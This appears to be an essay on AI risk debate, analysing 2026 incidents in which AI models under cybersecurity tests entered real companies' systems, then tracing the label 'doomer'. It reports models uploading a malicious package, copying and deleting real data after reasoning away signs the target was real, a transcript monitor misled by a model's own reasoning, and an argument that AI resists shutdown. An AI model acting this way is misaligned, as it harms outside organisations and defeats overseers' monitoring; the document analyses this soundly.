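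The companies' defenders can answer that the old methods don't fit AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that software safety engineering assumes people explicitly programmed the system's control structure, and nobody programs a neural network that way. Carlucci and colleagues themselves set aside fault trees and FMEA for loss of control because those methods trace accidents to failures of individual parts. Experts don't agree on a replacement either. European rules call for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 specialists, report no consensus on what that is.

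This answers part of the criticism, because it explains why a company might not publish a fault tree for superintelligence. It would also be unfair to demand the kind of figures that aircraft makers can supply. But Khlaaf, as Mylius notes, has proposed using STPA to study behaviour that emerges when complex systems interact, and STPA requires neither failure statistics nor a theory of how the model works. A company can list its losses, draw its control structure and say who has the authority to stop an agent, even if it understands little about how the agent works.

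## One set of incidents described in three ways

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had entered real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Writers mostly agreed on the facts but described the incidents very differently.

### What happened

On 9 September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases from tests of its model, Claude. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the exercises. In each one, a model had to find a piece of secret information in the systems of an invented company. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Nobody told Claude which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, because the tests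 were meant to measure their capabilities.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it within the hour. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but Mythos 5 still got into one company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and copied and deleted some of the company's data. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon its task. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

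In early August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Irregular calling the incident "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Google made a similar disclosure on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped after identifying them as real.

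Commentators often discuss two other cases alongside these. In one, OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment before reaching Hugging Face. In the other, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests, where Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions.

### What the models made of the evidence

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. By September the company had changed its view and found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the internet was real, and a reckless willingness to do harm in pursuit of the task.

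Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the original had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the original's written reasoning clearly identified only about 1% as real. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original, but the original still described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation.

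The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead about as often. It gave up its original route only when they told it outright that the host was on the public internet.

Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google doesn't consider Gemini's behaviour misalignment. Gemini did stop, but that is only weak support for Google's view. Anthropic's research model stopped too, but when researchers replayed that moment, it stopped only about one time in 18.

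### The case as alarm

The alarming version is that AI models have started attacking companies and their makers can't control them. Chan (2026) put the escape in the headline, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. WDBO's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* described Meta's model as going online "on its own" and included it among several models "going rogue". CTV News reported that, in the same case, an error by the testing partner had given the model internet access.

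The escape story doesn't fit Anthropic's case well, because the models' test environment was already open. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, the cause "was not a model deciding to break out." The phrase "on its own" also leaves out that testers had told the models to attack something. The strongest language fits OpenAI's case better, because its models did break out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, called that case "a total failure of alignment training".

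A more careful version of the alarmist account could drop the cage metaphor and still be worrying. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet was simulated and published it. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about a third. These rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right that the setting was fake. Still, more capable models could do much more damage if they behave the same way, and Anthropic itself calls the summer's incidents "valuable warning shots".

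People don't always notice warning shots. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that in April Anthropic had described an earlier model, Mythos Preview, getting out of its test environment and posting on public web pages. Hardly anyone in the media or government reacted. Perhaps people pay attention to a warning shot only when it has a victim.

### The case as precaution

Supporters of precaution can make their case without settling what Mythos 5 believed. The testers took models of unknown ability, removed their safeguards, told them to attack and assumed that the environment was sealed. A precautionary rule would have required them to show that it was sealed before they started. Helen Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, argued that OpenAI's case exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy.

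Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. Outside testers must now meet set requirements before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The company also cites the incidents as a reason to pace AI development so that safety research can keep up.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues that government bans on whole categories of experiments will slow progress without making anyone safer. It compares OpenAI's case with the Morris worm, a student's program that spread out of control in 1988 and infected about a tenth of the machines on the internet. The lasting response was an emergency coordination team, which others gradually extended into an international network.

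"Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the failures that complex systems produce even when people run them well. Perrow drew a more precautionary lesson, that society might have to redesign or abandon some of those systems. The term also fits the misconfiguration cases poorly, because better management might have prevented them. Anthropic admits that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

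But precaution can backfire if it stops the tests. Developers run them to learn what a model can do before they release it, and Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. A government that banned these tests might leave the public with models whose abilities nobody had measured. Requiring proof that the test environment is secure would be better.

### The case as hazard analysis

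An engineer would ask which barriers should have protected outsiders and why none did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) finds the same three conditions in the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases. Testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the models in real time, and the models had some route to the internet. The institute rates the incidents at Level 2 on its loss-of-control scale, which runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). It complains that other commentary was either "very alarmist" or played the incidents down.

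Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reads like an engineer's report. The firm had unknowingly given its invented company a name that matched a real web domain. Irregular reports that such incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, so even rare incidents can occur. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a developer running 10,000 independent tests would have a 63% chance of at least one incident.

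Irregular also says that no model's behaviour in the case of the shared name was particularly notable, because most leading models could easily have broken into such a poorly protected site. The poor protection explains why the models succeeded, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing that the company was real. A model's willingness to stop is also a barrier, and it matters most when other barriers have failed.

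Anthropic's assessment includes a finding that is useful for hazard analysis. A monitor that reads transcripts after the event would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. A supervisor who relies on an agent's own account of its work is therefore likely to miss the agent's mistakes.

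The other finding is that Anthropic chose to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises that rewarded it for giving up when a task was impossible. Employees had found this version more usable than one trained with the exercises. The company now calls that choice a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned.

Analysts also have to agree on what counts as a loss. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that uses AI to write its entries. One entry on the Meta case, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), reports that "no damage occurred". Another, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), classifies the changes to the other company's systems as harm to property.

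| | Alarm | Precaution | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the problem | Models attacked real companies, and one explained away the signs that it was doing so | Testers ran models of unknown ability on an unproven assumption | Several barriers were missing or failed together |
| Who must prove what | People who warn must show that the behaviour points to something worse | Developers and testers must show that a test is safe before it starts | Whoever relies on a barrier must show that it works |
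| Remedy | Public pressure to slow down or stop | Outside checks before testing, and slower development | Isolation, clear limits, live monitoring and better training |
| Evidence that would change the verdict | More capable models reliably stop in realistic tests | Checks show that the environment is sealed and that models stop if it isn't | An incident happens with every barrier in place |
| What it leaves out | The open connection and the order to attack | What nobody learns if testing stops | Whether anyone should build more capable models |

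### Writers who compare the styles

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of grave danger from AI but rejected "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. He asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and discussed what might go wrong, including AI systems with dangerous aims of their own and misuse by terrorists or dictators. In his view, sensational voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, demanded extreme measures without enough evidence and provoked a backlash. He wanted people to admit uncertainty and governments to intervene as narrowly as they could.

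Amodei criticizes doomerism even though he puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%. He differs from doomers mostly in that he describes particular dangers along with ways to prevent them, which brings him closer to hazard analysis. His remedy has also changed. In January he thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, but in September he asked the industry to slow down, partly because of OpenAI's incident. That is a reasonable response to new evidence, but it also shows how quickly a narrow remedy can come to look inadequate.

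In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as "a separate species", whether in hopeful or frightening visions. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which still allows for enormous effects. They would rather make society more resilient by strengthening its defences than try to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. They argue that such restriction concentrates the technology in a few organizations and leaves everyone dependent on those organizations not to fail.

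The summer's incidents give their argument mixed support. PyPI's own defences removed the malicious package within an hour, and better security at the companies Claude entered would have stopped some of the damage. But defenders can't recover from an attack they haven't detected. Claude's developer, Anthropic, found the intrusions, and when it contacted two of the three organizations in its July report, neither had noticed.

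Stuart Russell compares AI with nuclear power. A company that wants to run a reactor must analyse how the reactor could fail and show a regulator that a serious accident is sufficiently unlikely. Russell thinks AI developers should have the same duty, with a much stricter limit if the possible loss is human extinction. His proposal combines the precautionary burden of proof with the methods of hazard analysis. But since nobody can yet calculate the risk of losing control of AI, a strict version of his rule would probably stop the most advanced projects for some time. Russell would reply that developers' inability to calculate the risk is a reason to wait.

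### Where speakers disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for exactly where people who discuss AI risk disagree. They used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into five types of premises: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, counting only the basic disagreements from which others followed.

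| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that capable AI will arrive gradually and that good systems can keep bad ones in check, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance. Both consider extinction unacceptable.

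One weakness of the study is that speakers often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues reply that other researchers who brought opposing experts together for months also found disagreement mainly about causes and forecasts. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and voters may well disagree more about values.

The dispute over the cybersecurity tests fits this pattern. Hardly anyone denies that the models entered real systems, but people disagree about why the models did it and whether more capable ones will do worse. Further tests could help answer both questions, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

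### Where the framings combine and conflict

Anthropic's September assessment uses all three framings. The company calls the incidents warning shots, supports pacing and lists the barriers that failed. The framings are compatible because they serve different purposes. Alarm can get people to pay attention, precaution can determine who has to supply the evidence, and hazard analysis can identify what that evidence should cover.

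The framings differ on when the matter is closed. Irregular says that it fixed the problem before the first disclosure and that there are "no active issues today". This may be enough for an engineer concerned only with that test environment. But sealing the environment doesn't explain why some models continued after recognizing a real target or seeing strong evidence of one, which still matters to anyone worried about more capable models.

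They also conflict over blame. Anthropic described its July review as a "blameless postmortem", a common engineering practice in which investigators look for causes without punishing anyone, so that staff will report mistakes. People who raise the alarm usually name a culprit. If every disclosure produces headlines about rogue AI, companies have less reason to search their records, and Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched. But outsiders whose systems the models entered never agreed to a blameless process, and a company that investigates itself may be too quick to excuse itself, as Anthropic arguably was in July. An independent investigator with full access to the transcripts could protect honest reporting inside the company while telling the public who was responsible.

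## Where "doomer" and "doom merchant" come from and who uses them

Dario Amodei rejected "doomerism" in his January 2026 essay, but by September he was being called a doomer himself. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) covered Donald Trump's attack on AI leaders who had urged restraint, under a headline about his "war on AI doomers". "Doomer" has had several senses over the past twenty years, and most survive in the AI debate.

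### Doomsayers and merchants

Merriam-Webster gives two early senses of "doomer", a judge who pronounces a sentence and a person who foretells misfortune, with an example from a late sixteenth-century play. It dates "doomsayer" only to 1953, and its recent examples of that word concern the dollar and the climate.

"Doom merchant" can simply mean someone who keeps going on about doom, though it sounds like an accusation of profiting from fear. Green's Dictionary of Slang defines the slang word *merchant* as a man or fellow, especially an adept of a particular interest. Its first quotation, from a sermon before Edward VI, is about the "crafty merchant" who sets brother against brother. Thesaurus.com treats *doom merchant* as a synonym of "doomsayer" and illustrates it with a 2021 BBC quotation about a man who wasn't really "a gloom and doom merchant".

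The commercial sense is clearer in a related insult, *dread merchant*, which Word Spy defines as a person who makes a living by predicting disasters and traces to a 1996 article about the millennium bug. Peter de Jager, who had warned about the bug since 1993, said people had called him a "dread merchant" and a "fearmonger". When he announced in 1999 that programmers would fix the problem in time, and that he would spend midnight on a transatlantic flight to prove it, critics called him a fraud for being too calm.

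Few people seem to use "doom merchant" about AI. The usual word is "doomer", and "doomsayer" is used less often. The idea behind "doom merchant", that some people trade in fear, is fairly common, though. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* describes people who warn about AI as "new Jeremiahs" who appeared just as "the market for climate alarmism" collapsed.

### From oil forums to a cartoon

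The modern term "doomer" caught on among people who worried about peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts to decline for good. In February 2005 a member of a peak-oil forum sorted the other posters into optimists, moderates and doomers, who thought the human race was finished. Some people accepted the name. A month later, another member told a self-described doomer that he couldn't be one, because nobody who thought all effort was futile would write a book and hundreds of posts about the problem.

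In September 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had given up on friends, love and the future. The name was a play on "boomer", and the joke was about despair in general.

Climate campaigners took up the word at about the same time, mostly to criticize people gloomier than themselves. The climatologist Michael Mann attacked "doomist" writing because he thought it would lead people to do nothing, as outright denial does. In the AI debate, by contrast, those who use the word usually oppose drastic action and apply it to people who demand it.

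Merriam-Webster's definition of "doomer" fits the AI debate rather badly. The entry, updated in July 2025, mentions AI as one of the subjects people are doomers about, and describes doomers as extreme pessimists who often believe that nothing can be done. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are about as pessimistic as anyone in the debate, but they want an international treaty, which would be pointless if they thought catastrophe was inevitable, so they also aren't doomers in the sense the forum member used in 2005.

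### "Alarmists" and Luddites

In the 2010s, the usual word for people who warned about AI was "alarmist". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines two centuries earlier. In December 2015, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an "artificial intelligence apocalypse". The nine other nominees included campaigners against autonomous weapons and states that restricted automatic licence-plate readers. ITIF said modern Luddites want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change".

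The AI alarmists won the award with 27% of a public vote. ITIF (2016) described them as "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" and named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither man was personally a Luddite and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. His complaint was more careful than the award's name suggests: he said that phrases such as Musk's "summoning the demon" frightened policymakers and the public, which could reduce support for research.

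The previous year's main award had gone to state governments that stopped Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs, from selling directly to customers. ITIF had thus treated Musk as a victim of Luddism a year before it treated him as a leading Luddite. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the whole exercise "dumb".

Other sceptics used ridicule. The best-known line came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In a longer version from 2015, in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he says that overpopulation on Mars might be a serious problem hundreds of years from now, once people have settled there. The short version makes the danger sound absurd rather than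 distant. Anyone who applied the longer version's timescale to AI would have greatly underestimated how fast it would improve.

Sceptics also said that the people worried about AI weren't experts. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes a *Popular Science* article that contrasted Musk's "spooky stories" with the views of "genuine" AI researchers, who supposedly weren't worried. According to the post, critics had retreated to this claim after conceding that some academics and businesspeople were worried. That claim became much harder to defend in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement on extinction. This may have helped "doomer" to spread, because the word describes an attitude and so can apply to experts too.

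### The word moves to AI

By 2023 "doomer" was a common term for people who feared AI would cause a catastrophe. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* ran under the joke heading "don't-be-a-doomer dept" and blamed respectable newspapers for an "out-of-control panic". TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* came out about a week after President Biden signed an executive order on AI that autumn. It conceded that doomers might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but said others were exploiting them.

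The doomers' opponents, who want AI developed as fast as possible, became known as accelerationists in 2023. Investors such as Marc Andreessen, who attacked the warnings about AI in an essay that year, gave them money and attention. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in November, some journalists explained the dispute as a fight between doomers and accelerationists, but many people belonged to both camps. Altman himself had signed the extinction statement in May and continued to build more powerful models.

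Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) complained mainly that the doomers, whom it called "wannabe Cassandras", were also some of the industry's biggest champions. Salon's use of "doomer" could therefore include people who were speeding AI up, while most accelerationists used the word for people who wanted to slow it down.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, gave "doomer" a political meaning in 2025 when he said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. The phrase is modelled on "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's name for the alliance between the armed forces and arms makers.

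Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do the most good they can. In her account, these donors have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and the largest by far is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy.

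The concentration of funding matters and is fair to point out, but the $1 billion that Sacks called "propaganda money" pays for study as well as advocacy. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy also funds technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that comparison to show what the donors achieved.

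Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks thought. He also said that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. If he is right, the supposed billion-dollar campaign has not spread its message to most of them.

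### September 2026: from "doomer" to "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump posted a series of messages about AI. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes the main ones. He wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and that China was the only one happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

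The same day he called Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and they agreed there was too much alarmism about AI. Basu reports that Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments.

"Doomer" doesn't appear in any of the posts that ABC News and Basu quote, and "hoax" is a different charge. A doomer sincerely believes in a danger that the critic thinks is exaggerated, while someone who takes part in a hoax knows the story is false. Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon shows that his belief is sincere, which is evidence against a hoax but would only confirm to a critic that he was a doomer.

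The week before, as Jacob Coxon's resignation thread spread, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the reaction was a "psyop", a coordinated attempt at psychological manipulation. According to Basu, they linked it to the coming elections and to the threat from freely available AI models. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

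His explanation is hard to reconcile with Trump's. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would ruin the big AI companies, campaigning for them would make little sense as a tactic.

On 10 September, Stewartson (2026) also alleged a psyop, but he blamed the AI companies. In *AI could kill all humans!*, he wrote about "the Unrelenting Psyops of the Chatbot Industrial Complex" and accused the companies of encouraging the myth that there are hidden beings inside their chatbots. Within about a week, critics had described the same warnings both as an operation to damage the AI industry and as an operation by the industry itself.

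### Who else uses it

Critics on the left mostly object to what the warnings leave out. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco companies of the 1950s. He writes that tobacco companies answered bad news about their product by asking for more research, whereas AI companies flood the discussion with possible future dangers. Unlike Sacks, these writers think the industry has too little regulation.

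Some scientists who doubt the technology use the same vocabulary. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus blames the loudest doomers for overselling generative AI. He thinks this encouraged governments to use unreliable systems in war, and that people may not listen when a real AGI arrives. In his view, the doomers are wrong mainly because they overestimate AI. But he could accept a pause of several years, which is more restraint than Amodei has asked for.

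Ben Recht prefers religious language. In November 2026, in a week of posts about p(doom) to "celebrate" Anthropic's share sale, he wrote of a "millenarian death cult" and "crazy Bay Area doomsayers". Millenarians expect an imminent end of the world, or at least of the present order. Other critics don't label the people they disagree with. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and AI "the latest in a series of panics".

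People inside AI companies also distance themselves from doomers, most clearly Amodei in his essay. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* remarks that the executives were now the ones telling everyone to calm down. Gizmodo doesn't quote Lehane using the word "doomer", so his comments are weaker evidence about the label than about the mood inside OpenAI.

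Journalists increasingly use these words as ordinary descriptions. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* puts "Doomsayer" before Coxon's name like a job title, and Lichtenberg called his resignation an "AI doomer moment" in a fairly even-handed article. Neither was necessarily meant as an insult, but a reader who knows "doomer" from Sacks or the 4chan cartoon may take it as one.

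Commentators also distance themselves from the label before warning about AI. Strom's (2026) conservative column, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped Doesn't Mean That It Can't*, calls the doomerism overhyped but lists cyberattacks, control of information and economic damage as real dangers. Sumner's (2026) *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers* tells readers who distrust the AI companies that those companies' products could still cause a worldwide disaster. Sumner evidently expected these readers to reject the label even if they accepted the danger.

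### What the people so labelled would prefer

Some people who are called doomers have partly adopted the word. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people who work on AI risk sometimes use "doomer" among themselves, without mockery, as shorthand for a familiar set of views. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and others about why they were still worried. He titled his introduction *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* and opened the article with "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer," clearly without meaning to mock them. But outsiders use the word much more often than the people it describes do.

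In 2023 a member of an online forum for people who study AI risk set out the main objections to the word "doomer". One was that it turns a belief into an identity, and it is harder to leave a tribe than to revise a probability when new evidence appears. Another was that it is ambiguous. The writer had assumed that a doomer was someone who put the chance of catastrophe at about 80%, but got several different definitions after asking people at a party.

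"Doomer" can mean someone who thinks extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, someone who thinks it is probable, or someone who thinks it is inevitable. Hinton is a doomer only in the first sense, while Yudkowsky is one in the first two. The third sense is closest to the dictionary definition, but it fits hardly anyone prominent in the AI debate.

The name also suggests someone who dislikes technology, which is often wrong. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who has studied the Bay Area's AI safety community, told TechTarget that its members broadly agree that generative AI is a source of both "incredible promise and incredible peril".

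The forum writer suggested saying "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned" instead, or just stating the belief. Others pointed out that "AI pessimist" would also describe Timnit Gebru, who expects plenty of harm from AI but is scathing about the extinction argument. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a scale with a separate name for each range of probabilities. The examples in the last column use estimates from earlier sections and are not his.

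| Bensinger's term | Chance of catastrophe | Someone in that range |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI risk fractionalist" | Below 2% | The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament (0.38% by 2100) |
| "AGI-wary" | About 2–20% | Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%) |
| "AGI-alarmed" | About 20–80% | Geoffrey Irving (about 50%) |
| "AGI-grim" | Above 80% | Yudkowsky and Soares (nearly certain, if anyone builds superintelligence) |

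Bensinger suggested separate terms for people's views on whether and when to build AGI, because "doomer" conflates the two questions. His scale is much more precise than the label, but hardly anyone uses it, and a term like "AGI risk fractionalist" is too long for a headline.

One critic defended the label by saying that a movement spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme must expect people to talk about it, and that those people need a name for it. Its members used to say "AI safety", but Yudkowsky dropped that term because he thought people working on smaller problems had taken it over. His replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on outside the movement. The critic said he would rather use a rude name than an inaccurate one, but would gladly switch to any name the members agreed on.

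He is right that the movement needs a name, but "doomer" isn't accurate either if it covers both a 10% estimate and near-certainty. A writer discussing one person can usually avoid the problem by using a few more words to say what that person expects and wants.

### Names for the other side

People who warn about AI also label their opponents. The term "AI risk denier" borrows from the climate debate and suggests that the opponent rejects settled science. That is unfair while experts still disagree so widely about extinction. At least one critic was so offended at being called a risk denier that others cited the reaction as a reason not to complain about "doomer".

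"Accelerationist" is different because many of the people it describes chose it. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", an online movement whose name mocks effective altruism, put "e/acc" next to their names on social media. Basu applies "accelerationist" to Trump, who would probably welcome the label. Effective accelerationists call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. "Decel" is meant as an insult, but it is more precise than "doomer" in one respect, because it refers to what people want done about AI and not to how frightened they are. Since September 2026 it would fit Amodei and Altman, who have both asked for a slower pace.

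## How the label sets an argument aside, and when suspicion of motive is fair

Someone who answers "AI could escape human control" with "you're a doomer" has described the speaker without addressing the claim. Logicians call this an ad hominem argument, and it isn't always a mistake. A jury should know that the defence is paying an expert witness, because jurors can't repeat her tests and have to decide how far to trust her. But if she shows the jurors a correct calculation, her fee doesn't make it wrong.

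### What people do with the word

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that "AI risk doomers" sound extreme because they have "whipped themselves into a frenzy", not because they know something other people don't. This describes the speakers instead of addressing their claims about AI, so it gives them no argument to refute. Their claims could be true even if they are in a frenzy.

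Andreessen also groups together people who disagree with each other. In his passage on the "true believers" he links to a report of Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, and says that these people want restrictions ranging from a ban on AI to airstrikes and nuclear war. Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Later in his own essay, Andreessen also counts people who worry about hate speech or lost jobs as doomers. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objects that Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic of AI", though Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

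People lump critics of the AI industry together in the same way. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe how people sort the debate into two camps, one concerned with present harms and the other with extinction. They warn that this makes stereotyping easier and hides anyone whose opinions cut across both camps.

The label also implies a motive, and Andreessen suggests three. The first is money, since he says professional AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". The second is vanity. He quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". The third is religion, because he thinks worry about AI has become an apocalypse cult. Each may be true of somebody, though a person paid to warn about AI need not believe the warnings, as a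 cult member would. When Jacobs followed a link that was supposed to show a university paying people to attack AI, he found researchers already at Stanford who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

Finally, people can make it embarrassing to agree that AI is dangerous. In The New York Times' *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, Cal Newport suggests that if AI companies keep issuing dire warnings, it may be time to "transform dread into ridicule". Andreessen went further in a manifesto. 404 Media reports that he called impeding AI "a form of murder" and listed "existential risk" among the names of a long campaign to demoralize society. He added that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but few people would want to be known for holding an idea he likened to murder. A politician who privately finds the danger plausible then has a reason to keep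 quiet, unrelated to the evidence.

### The premises that survive the label

Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning behind the fear of losing control step by step. In a shortened form it runs:

1. Developers may build an AI system far more capable than people, perhaps quickly, if AI helps to improve AI.
2. They can't specify exactly what they want such a system to do, so its goals may differ from theirs.
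3. Whatever its goals, it will do better if it keeps running, keeps those goals and gains resources.
4. It will therefore tend to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change it.
5. It will be capable enough to succeed.
6. People could therefore lose control permanently, and perhaps die.

Calling everyone who believes this argument a doomer doesn't change how likely any of its five premises are, and neither would the believers being rich, frightened or devout. A critic has to show that one of the premises is false or very doubtful, or that the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

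Critics can do this, and those who use the label often do it in the same article. Andreessen argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This would refute the third premise if it were right, but it probably isn't, because a chess program isn't alive either and still defends its king. He raises a stronger objection when he asks what evidence would prove the warnings wrong, since there is no good answer for some of the best-known ones.

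Newport disputes the first premise. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that simply enlarging today's language models "won't be nearly enough". People can test that claim as the models develop, and the pace of progress has counted against similar claims. In the same post he calls the staff of the AI companies "far too weird" to act reasonably. Even if that is true, it has no bearing on whether superintelligence is possible.

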